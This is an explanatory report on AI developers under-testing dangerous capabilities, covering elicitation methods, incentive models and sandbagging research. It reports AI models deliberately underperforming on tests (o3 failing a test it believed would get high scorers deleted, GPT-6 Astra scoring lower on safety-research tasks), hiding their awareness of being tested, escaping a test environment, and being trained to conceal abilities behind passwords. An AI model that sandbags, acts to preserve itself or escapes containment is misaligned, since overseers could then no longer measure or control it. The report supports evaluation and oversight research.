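# Under-testing by AI developers: incentives to leave capabilities unmeasured, and outside assessors as a remedy

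## What capability tests measure, and how they can come out too low

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. The companies run these tests on their own products, and the results affect when they release a model and with what safeguards. Under-testing is testing that leaves part of a model's ability unmeasured. It can happen because testers run out of time or do careless work. A developer may also prefer a low score, since a high one can delay a release, and researchers now worry that a model might deliberately underperform without being told to.

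Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers get it to try its best, while propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do without prompting. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives answering questions about the synthesis of chemical agents and finding and exploiting a software flaw as examples of capabilities, and resisting shutdown and withholding information from a user as examples of propensities. A model can have an ability that it never displays unprompted, and a malicious user would look for such abilities.

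### From a risk to a number

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes four steps in a typical capability evaluation. The testers first choose a risk and a way to measure it, such as the number of backdoors (hidden entrances) a model slips into a company's code each month. They then build a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous activity but is safe to run. For backdoors, this could be a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert them while a monitor watches. The third step is elicitation, in which people playing the attacker try to draw out the model's full ability by prompting it to carry out the most promising attacks. Finally, the testers extrapolate from the proxy task to estimate how many backdoors a model might insert in an actual deployment.

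One common, quick kind of proxy task, described by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, consists of hundreds of automatically scored questions. More demanding proxy tasks give the model a computer and a goal. Both kinds leave out part of the real task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model that scores 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but the problems real attackers work on don't come from such a set.

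Elicitation has no natural end. Testers can always write another prompt or spend another week, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

### Why a low score proves little

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows only that it failed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts the testers used. Safety decisions need an upper bound, because a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to claim that the people who get hold of it cannot make it do the dangerous task.

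A model's test score can fall far below what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of memory error. After a project called Naptime put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. That is an old model and an extreme case, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might depend less on such software. Other evidence suggests the problem is general, though. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found that for certain multi-step tasks, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn previously unseen abilities out of models, sometimes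 long after release.

Researchers disagree on whether testing can ever supply an upper bound on what a model can do. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a test that yields such a bound, a number that particular models will not exceed in a particular setting. The bound only has to hold for particular people. If a hundred full-time contractors try to misuse a model and fail, a lone terrorist with less skill and less time will probably fail too. This reasoning holds only while conditions stay the same. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone run and alter it), the testers would have to stand in for the whole research community and whatever it invents later, and Redwood Research doubts that they can.

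Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle the comparison between testers and attackers when the risk is misuse by humans. They still think it extremely likely that evaluations of their time missed either abilities or routes of attack. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether testers actually do better than the attackers they stand in for, which depends on budgets and deadlines as much as on theory.

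The comparison also leaves out whether the model cooperates. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that, without cooperation, behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's capabilities. A model that can detect every difference its evaluator can detect is able to behave exactly like a model that lacks the capability being tested. Stronger elicitation does not help in that case, but an evaluator that can detect finer differences can help. The theorem shows that such imitation is possible but leaves open whether any existing model does it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded similarly, without a formal proof, that current tests in general cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes a modest remedy, asking developers to publish their scores as lower bounds and to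 disclose the elicitation used to obtain them.

### Elicitation methods, from cheap to costly

Prompting costs least. Testers reword the request, or tell the model to plan and to break the task into parts.

Repeated sampling means letting a model try a task many times and keeping the best answer. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.8^k, or 36% for two attempts and 59% for four. Real gains are often smaller because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly. The method also needs a way to pick out the right answer, which is easy in hacking, where a break-in either works or doesn't, and much harder in biology.

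A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Building one takes engineering time. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several variants: access to a command line or the internet, a loop in which the model refines its own work, and groups of copies that criticise one another. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation methods improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

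Developers train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and in a test a refusal can look just like an inability to do the task. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained to comply. An outsider with access only to the public product has to find a way around the refusals instead.

Fine-tuning, usually the most expensive method, means training a finished model further on chosen examples or rewards, in this case using tasks like those in the test. It requires computing power, good training material and the right kind of access to the model. Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning will remove underperformance if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so. The second condition fails when human graders cannot tell a model's best work from something worse. Experiments are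 needed to determine how well fine-tuning recovers an ability that someone has hidden on purpose.

### Capability thresholds, and one model with three scores

O'Brien notes that under the safety policies of Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), the way the company releases, safeguards and monitors a model depends on the level of risk it has reached, which evaluations help the company judge. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which such a policy, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest level is "Critical". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI described a model at that level in cybersecurity as one that, with proper tools and access, could discover new security flaws and work out an attack on secure systems without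 a human guiding each step.

Developers do report that their models meet these thresholds. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the lower "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, and that the company applied its strongest safeguards yet. When a threshold is defined in words, the developer still decides which test scores meet it.

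In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 hacking tasks, and its policy requires costly safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of them. In the first week, its testers use plain prompts and allow one attempt per task, and the model scores 20%. They spend two more weeks building a scaffold that gives the model a command line and several attempts per task, and the score rises to 35%. Then they remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it on practice tasks for two months, and the score rises to 60%.

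If the company had stopped after three weeks, it would have drawn a false conclusion from an accurate score. The 35% result would have reflected under-elicitation, meaning a score below what the model could reach with more effort, whatever the reason. The elicitation gap is the difference between the reported score and the score a capable, motivated user could reach with the same model. If such a user could reach 60%, the gap is 25 points. If s is the reported score, g the gap and T the threshold, the model is safely below the threshold only if s + g < T. With a score of 35 and a threshold of 50, the gap would have to be under 15 points. The test results don't include g, but the company can estimate it by trying harder, or by checking how much earlier models' scores rose after release and adding a margin.

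The 60% is still a lower bound, but it is enough to establish that the model has crossed the threshold. If the score had been low, the company would have needed further argument to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. The size of the gap also depends on what access people have to the model. Customers who can only send it prompts may never get far above 35%, whereas anyone with published or stolen weights could fine-tune it as the company did.

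### Four causes of a low score

The model may simply lack the ability. In that case the score is right, and more effort would change little.

Test scores can also come out too low because testers lack effort or time, even when they don't want a low score. Careless testers may use a harness that cuts off the instructions halfway, or count refusals as failures without looking into them. A competent team with one week before launch may know that fine-tuning would raise the score but have no time to do it.

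Developer sandbagging is when a developer deliberately makes its model score low, through weak testing or through training. Because sandbagging is defined by intent, a low score alone cannot prove it. The evidence would have to come from what the developer's staff knew, which methods they dropped, and why they dropped them.

In model sandbagging, a model strategically underperforms on its own initiative, without its developer wanting it to. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report allows that a model could do worse on dangerous-capability tests either because humans instructed it to or because it chose to.

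Some cases are hard to sort this way. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published a study of GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship, which IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes. The researchers built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like AI safety research and the other like research into making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

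Excluding open refusals narrowed Astra's gap only to 5 points. When the researchers also excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its ability or trying to influence its own release. An OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* thought the simpler explanation was that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" and does not want to refuse outright. On that reading, this was not model sandbagging in the strict sense, and the testers were not to blame. But anyone who took the 10% as the model's ability would have missed more than a third of what it did when the task was labeled differently.

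### Evaluation awareness

Researchers take model sandbagging seriously largely because models have become good at noticing tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than real use. In a November 2026 study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models reasoned in a test of whether they heed warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases from real use.

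Counts of how often a model recognizes a test rely on what the model writes down, so they may be too low. O'Brien reports that in UK AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

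Noticing a test does not by itself move a model's score in a particular direction. Hsu and Arnesen's models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look safe. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly and in 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The study measured propensity in only six models, and its test cases only approximately matched real use, so it provides no direct evidence about hidden abilities.

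To sandbag a capability test, a model would also need a reason to score low. In a 2025 experiment recounted by O'Brien, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Because the researchers planted the note, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

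## Why a developer might test too little

A developer can test too little even if nobody there wants a false result. Thorough testing costs money, and a high score on a test for dangerous abilities can cost much more. If the testers miss a dangerous ability, other people will suffer most of the harm, and those people can't tell beforehand how hard the testers tried. A company that weighed only its own gains and losses might therefore stop testing early. This argument is about incentives, so it can be sound even if no developer has ever acted on them.

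### The incentive argument, premise by premise

Thorough testing requires elicitation methods that take staff, computing power and weeks in which a rival may release something better. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) name competition between AI companies as one of two main causes of failed testing, along with uncertainty about how fast abilities grow. Competition can keep companies from building up good tests or from acting on the results. These conclusions come from a mathematical model, and all such testing was voluntary at the time. In a private lawsuit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers allege that competition led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to overrule his safety team and squeeze months of GPT-4o testing into one week.

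A company whose model scores high enough to cross a capability threshold may have to add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. While the model is withheld, it earns nothing and the company's lead over its competitors shrinks.

The harm from an ability that testing missed would fall mostly on people outside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear the risks of AI systems they can do little to examine. The developer would bear part of the damage through lawsuits and lost customers, but it can't lose more than it owns.

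Outsiders also can't see how much effort went into a test. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely learns the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Outside assessors with private access usually work under unpublished contracts, and the developer can influence what they test, when they test it and what they publish. The company's own experts know more, but *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) warns that they may have little incentive to deal with harms from their own organisation. The paper adds that a developer that reports its accidents damages its reputation and can't trust its competitors to report theirs. A developer that publishes an alarming test score faces much the same problem.

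### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A company has a new model with a 20% chance of being over a capability threshold. Full testing costs $5 million and always gives the right answer. If the model is over the threshold, the company must delay it and add safeguards, which costs $300 million and removes the danger completely. If the company tests fully, its expected cost is $5 million + 0.2 × $300 million, or $65 million.

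If the developer skips the testing, it releases the model without safeguards. A model over the threshold then has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $200 million. The developer bears a tenth of that, or $20 million.

| Expected effect of full testing (millions of dollars, invented) | For the developer | For society, developer included |
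|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing power | −5 | −5 |
| Delay and safeguards | −60 | −60 |
| Harm avoided | +20 | +200 |
| Net | −45 | +135 |

Even if a government paid the $5 million for the test, the developer would still lose $40 million by running it, because nearly all of the cost comes from what the company has to do after a high score. A company with no safety policy could run the same test, note the result and release the model anyway. So the safety policy that makes a test useful to the public also gives the company a reason to avoid learning the result.

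The developer would test willingly if it bore more than 32.5% of the harm (65 divided by 200), or if crossing the threshold cost it less than $75 million (5 + 0.2 × 75 = 20). The case for testing also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, full testing would save society only $20 million and cost $65 million. A developer whose managers believe the chance is 0.1% could skip the testing in good conscience.

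Companies can also choose something between full testing and none. Bova and colleagues give a formula for what they lose by it. Let y* be the threshold and y_t the model's true level of danger. The chance that the tests fail to detect that the model has crossed the threshold is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t,

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u. A miss becomes less likely as the tests grow more sensitive or as the model moves further past the threshold. If the testers have a 50% chance of missing a crossing, doubling the sensitivity at every level lowers it to 25%, and halving the sensitivity raises it to 71%.

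Suppose the invented company can buy a token test for $1 million that catches a quarter of crossings. A test that costs c million dollars and catches a share q of crossings has a net cost to the developer of c + 40q million dollars and a net benefit to society of 140q − c million. The token test's net cost to the developer is $11 million, compared with $45 million for the full test, and its net benefit to society is $34 million, compared with $135 million. If the company's policy requires a test but doesn't specify how thorough it must be, the company saves $34 million by choosing the token test and can still truthfully announce that it tested the model.

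Full testing is worthwhile compared with none only if the expected penalty for skipping it, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds $45 million. The fine must exceed $150 million if regulators detect under-testing 30% of the time, and $900 million if they detect it 5% of the time. If they investigate only after a catastrophe, the chance of detection falls to 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%, and the fine would have to exceed $22.5 billion, more than many companies could pay. Better detection allows smaller fines, which is one reason for proposals to let auditors inspect the testing before anything goes wrong.

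### Reasons a developer has to test well

The invented company considers only costs and gains nothing from a high score, but real developers sell their models' abilities. They publish programming and mathematics scores with every major release, and in some fields the ability customers pay for is close to the one a threshold covers. A model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so a developer that advertises its model as an excellent programmer can't easily claim that it is bad at hacking. The incentive to show ability is weaker in biology, where few customers ask for anything resembling weapons work. A company can also assign its best engineers to the scaffold for the programming tests and use a basic one for the danger tests. An assessor could learn something about the developer's effort by comparing the two scaffolds, but outsiders usually can't do this.

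Developers are also the first to use their own models, so those models could harm them first. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. A developer that underestimates a model's hacking ability may give it too much freedom inside the company.

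Liability, the duty to pay for damage one causes, raises the developer's share of the harm. In the invented example, raising that share from 10% to a little over 32.5% would be enough to make testing worthwhile. But liability can also make ignorance attractive, because plaintiffs often build their case on what the company knew. Lines's lawyers allege that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier likewise alleged, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, that the company "knowingly released" ChatGPT while it suppressed internal safety warnings. A thorough test that finds a danger leaves a record that such plaintiffs can use. A court may also blame a company for failing to test, so the effect of liability depends heavily on whether the law treats testing as a duty.

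Employees probably limit the worst behaviour at a large company. They know how many weeks the testers had, and they can object, resign or talk to journalists, so deliberate concealment is risky. They may do less to prevent thin testing. Lines's lawyers quote an OpenAI safety researcher's warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and say the rushed release went ahead anyway. Many employees also own shares in their company and gain from a fast release.

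Brundage and colleagues expect the market to help somewhat, since customers, investors and insurers would all benefit from reliable assurance. For now, these groups can't tell thorough testing from a token effort, so they can't pay more for thorough testing.

### Precautionary ratings

OpenAI has several times given a model a danger rating before it had firm evidence that the model deserved one. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card (the safety document it publishes with a model) that it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, it gave its new programming model the first "High" rating in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Anthropic similarly released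 Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections before it had settled whether the model needed them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, according to *Path to Astra*.

These decisions count against the simple view that developers chase low scores. A company set only on avoiding obligations could have pointed to the missing evidence and left each "High" rating off. But how strongly they count against it depends on what the ratings cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company thinks a model is 90% likely to be over the threshold, and that safeguards without any delay would cost $40 million. Testing first has an expected cost of 5 + 0.9 × 40, or $41 million, so the company saves $1 million by assuming the worst and going straight to the safeguards. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance and a cost of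 $300 million, assuming the worst would cost $300 million, against an expected $65 million for testing first. We should therefore expect precautionary ratings where a model is likely to be over the threshold or safeguards are cheap, and in those cases a developer has little reason to want a low score anyway.

ChatGPT agent fits this pattern, since OpenAI launched it on the day it announced the rating. OpenAI added safeguards because of the rating, but there was no visible delay. Astra's "Critical" rating is stronger evidence, because OpenAI limited the model's full hacking ability to a small group of testers, giving up something it could have sold. Even so, it began releasing the model to customers two days later. By then OpenAI's experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so few people would have believed a low rating for hacking.

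A high rating also exposes a developer to criticism, because it gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Five days after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the state's law with the release. OpenAI rejected the accusation.

Readers cannot tell from any of these ratings how thorough the testing was. When tests are weak, a company can sensibly assume that a model is "High" instead of trying to prove that it is below that level. But it still needs to know whether the model has reached "Critical", where the obligations are heavier, so it has the same motive to test lightly at that threshold.

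### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

If developers want low scores mainly because of what high scores would trigger, milder consequences should weaken that motive. Anthropic made the consequences milder in 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company could not provide adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

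Suppose the change lowers the cost of crossing the threshold in the invented example from $300 million to $50 million. Full testing now costs 5 + 0.2 × 50, or $15 million, and still saves the developer $20 million if the safeguards work as well as before, so the company would test willingly. But a pause is meant for cases where the safeguards are not good enough. If the milder response prevents only half of the harm, testing saves the developer $10 million, leaving it with a net loss of $5 million instead of $45 million. Society's net gain falls from $135 million to $85 million.

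So the change probably gives Anthropic less to lose from an honest high score, but it also makes the score matter less, because less follows from it. Which effect is larger depends on how much protection the company adds when it does not pause, and that can't be determined from the policy's text. The change may also make the company more candid, because it can admit a weakness in its tests more easily when the admission does not oblige it to stop work. The new policy relies on published Risk Reports, and Anthropic's 2026 report acknowledged that a model might underperform in dangerous-capability tests.

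A developer that is clearly ahead still has the old motive, since a pause remains possible only for a company with a significant lead. It could avoid a pause by reporting a low score or by judging its lead to be small. Outsiders would find the size of the lead at least as hard to check as the score.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited commercial pressure in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The case concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and, the state alleges, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that prioritised growth and rapid development over safety. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI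 over model security, public safety* quoted his later newsletter, which said OpenAI had "disregarded red flags".

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that it could not contain its models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that these were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court had ruled on the claims.

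OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside assessors in the week of the suit (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Four organisations agree that the problem goes beyond OpenAI, but they are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX along with it (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If competition causes these failures, one would expect to find them at several companies.

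If California proves its claims, it will have shown that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety, but not that it under-elicited its models. The state objects to where and how OpenAI tested the models, and it never claims in its account of the attack that the tests were too weak to reveal what they could do. It even faults OpenAI for removing protections from models during experiments, although testers have to remove a model's refusals to see its full ability. A developer could respond to such a suit by building a more secure test environment, which would make thorough testing more expensive, or by running fewer dangerous tests.

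California also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while Pusateri says that the company has engaged constructively. If the state is right, even an official with legal power to demand documents has not learned the full number of incidents.

The penalties in this case differ greatly from those in the invented example. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. Even if detection were certain, a single defendant would have to commit 18,000 violations to owe $45 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, which could be a far larger sum.

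### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen went much further than stopping a test early. In model years 2009 to 2015, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software identified the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. During a test, it switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

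The incentives resembled those in the invented example. Cleaner engines would have been more expensive or performed worse, other people breathed the fumes, and regulators saw the cars mainly in the laboratory. Outsiders uncovered the problem when engineers at West Virginia University measured diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads in 2013 and published the results in 2014. The federal agency and California's air regulator followed up, and Volkswagen confessed only when they refused to approve its diesel models for the next year without an explanation.

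In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, the US Department of Justice announced. A fine of that size would deter the invented developer even if its chance of getting caught were only 2%. It did not deter Volkswagen, because a penalty changes behaviour only if companies foresee it, and Volkswagen's managers had little reason to expect one so large. When seven makers of truck engines settled similar charges in 1998, their civil penalties totalled $83.4 million.

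The comparison with Volkswagen fails partly because Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on purpose, and nobody has produced comparable evidence against an AI developer. The incentives also differ. Volkswagen's customers and regulators both wanted clean cars, so a good test result helped the company with both groups, whereas an AI developer's customers want the capabilities that its safety testers hope not to find.

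Volkswagen also had to pass a test designed by the government, with a legal limit on emissions, so it needed secret software to get the result it wanted. AI developers have mostly written their own tests and thresholds. A developer that wanted a low score could stop testing early. Investigators would find no hidden program, and the schedule and budget might equally reflect an honest shortage of time. The nearest thing in AI to Volkswagen's software is a model that recognises when it is being tested, but models can learn to do that without their developer wanting it.

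The other difficulty is measurement. The engineers in West Virginia could buy or borrow a car and measure its emissions, but an outsider with access only to the public product can't measure an AI model so directly. If the outsider still gets a higher score than the developer reported, that proves under-elicitation, but it doesn't show whether the developer hid the ability, tested carelessly or ran out of time.

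## Experiments with models trained to hide an ability

Researchers can check an elicitation method on a model whose true score they know. They take a working model, train it to do badly at something, and see whether the method restores the original score. They call these deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. The experiments show what a developer could do to its model and what a tester could undo, but they are not evidence that any developer has done it.

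*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time, could be prompted to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on harmless general tests. The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models to hide such knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. They trained these models on artificial questions, but the models also hid their knowledge on WMDP, an established multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

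Van der Weij and colleagues also got models to aim for a particular score. The company with a 50% threshold in the earlier example could in principle train its model to score 45%, which would look more natural than a collapse to zero. Making a model copy the answers a weaker model would give was harder, and the researchers had only mediocre success.

### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) examines when a tester can use fine-tuning to bring back a hidden ability. In the paper, a model "possesses" an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform the task well. A prompt that tells the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. An ability the model possesses is hidden from a tester who doesn't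 know a prompt that works.

To build a password-locked model, the researchers collected two answers to each problem, one from a strong model and one from a weak model. They trained a third model to give the strong answer when the password surrounded the problem and the weak answer otherwise. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the training prompts that called for a weak answer, they included a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one. Without the right password, the locked model looks like an honest but less able model.

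The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and most of them imitated Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The researchers set aside 30% of the problems for elicitation and another 20% for the final test, so a model could not raise its score by memorising answers.

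Fine-tuning on good demonstrations (worked examples of the task) quickly removed the lock. On tasks that call for a long written answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred, probably because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less information than a whole program or proof and is easier to memorise.

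Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the model's hidden ability in the others. When the researchers locked both programming and mathematics in a single model, demonstrations of one unlocked the other, even if each had its own password. On MMLU, the extent of this transfer varied by subject. Testers may therefore be able to unlock a dangerous skill with demonstrations of a harmless one, which would be useful because good demonstrations of weapons work are hard to get and risky to keep.

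The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, an early open model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, and adding more such answers did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem arises whenever a model is better at a task than the people or models that write its demonstrations.

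If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favour those that earn a reward. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this for 50 rounds. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. In mathematics it did much worse with a model that imitated Pythia-1B, because Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that its imitator almost never produced a correct solution.

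Suppose a model produces 640 answers in each round of training. If it solves one problem in ten, about 64 answers will be correct, enough to fill the next training set. If it solves one in a thousand, fewer than one will be correct on average, so almost everything it then trains on will be wrong. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model to output random text, reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen. A model that sandbags thoroughly could resist this method for the same reason.

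One objection is that a lock added by fine-tuning may be shallow and therefore unusually easy to remove. The researchers tested this with very small models of 18 million parameters, trained to apply chains of simple functions to short lists of digits. They locked some models from the start of training and others only afterwards. The models locked from the start could still be unlocked with a small amount of data, though they needed two to four times as much as the others.

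Greenblatt and colleagues also listed reasons why real cases could be harder. They had trained their models to be good at the same task they then locked, which may have made the ability easier to recover. They also did not try to model a developer that deliberately protects the hidden ability against fine-tuning, so their quick recoveries apply mainly to models without such protection.

### The Elicitation Game

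In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) strengthened the lock and compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes a prompt. In steering, the tester changes these numbers while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed quantity to them, without changing the model's weights.

To make the stronger lock, the researchers applied circuit breaking to a password-locked model. This training method scrambles the model's internal states whenever the password is missing, whereas an ordinary password lock trains only the model's outputs. The researchers thought that changing the internal states as well as the answers would make the hidden ability harder to recover.

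On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of locked model, but steering did not. One effective method is to begin the model's answer with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct option. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended that testers use fine-tuning whenever they have the necessary access.

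Recovering the coding ability probably required fine-tuning because a program is much longer than a multiple-choice answer. A prompt that briefly tips the model toward the right answer is enough to get a single letter, but for a working program the effect must last for hundreds of words. Later evidence fits this explanation. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, applied a new steering method to one of the circuit-broken models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. On multiple-choice answers, the model seemed to recover 89% of the lost performance. But when it wrote freely, its text was often incoherent, and it recovered only 35% when incoherent answers were excluded from the gains. Testers who rely on multiple-choice questions can therefore overestimate how well an elicitation method works, as well as underestimate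 what a model can do.

### Fine-tuning with teachers weaker than the model

The 2024 experiments left open what testers should do with a model that surpasses all of their demonstrations. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, using a much larger model and a more hostile set-up. The Decoder describes the experiment in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers on instruction, which it did in up to 90% of cases. A second team tried to recover the model's real performance, with either GPT-4o-mini or the far weaker Llama 3.1-8B as a teacher. The first team knew the second team's methods in advance and could train the model against them. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and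 competitive programming.

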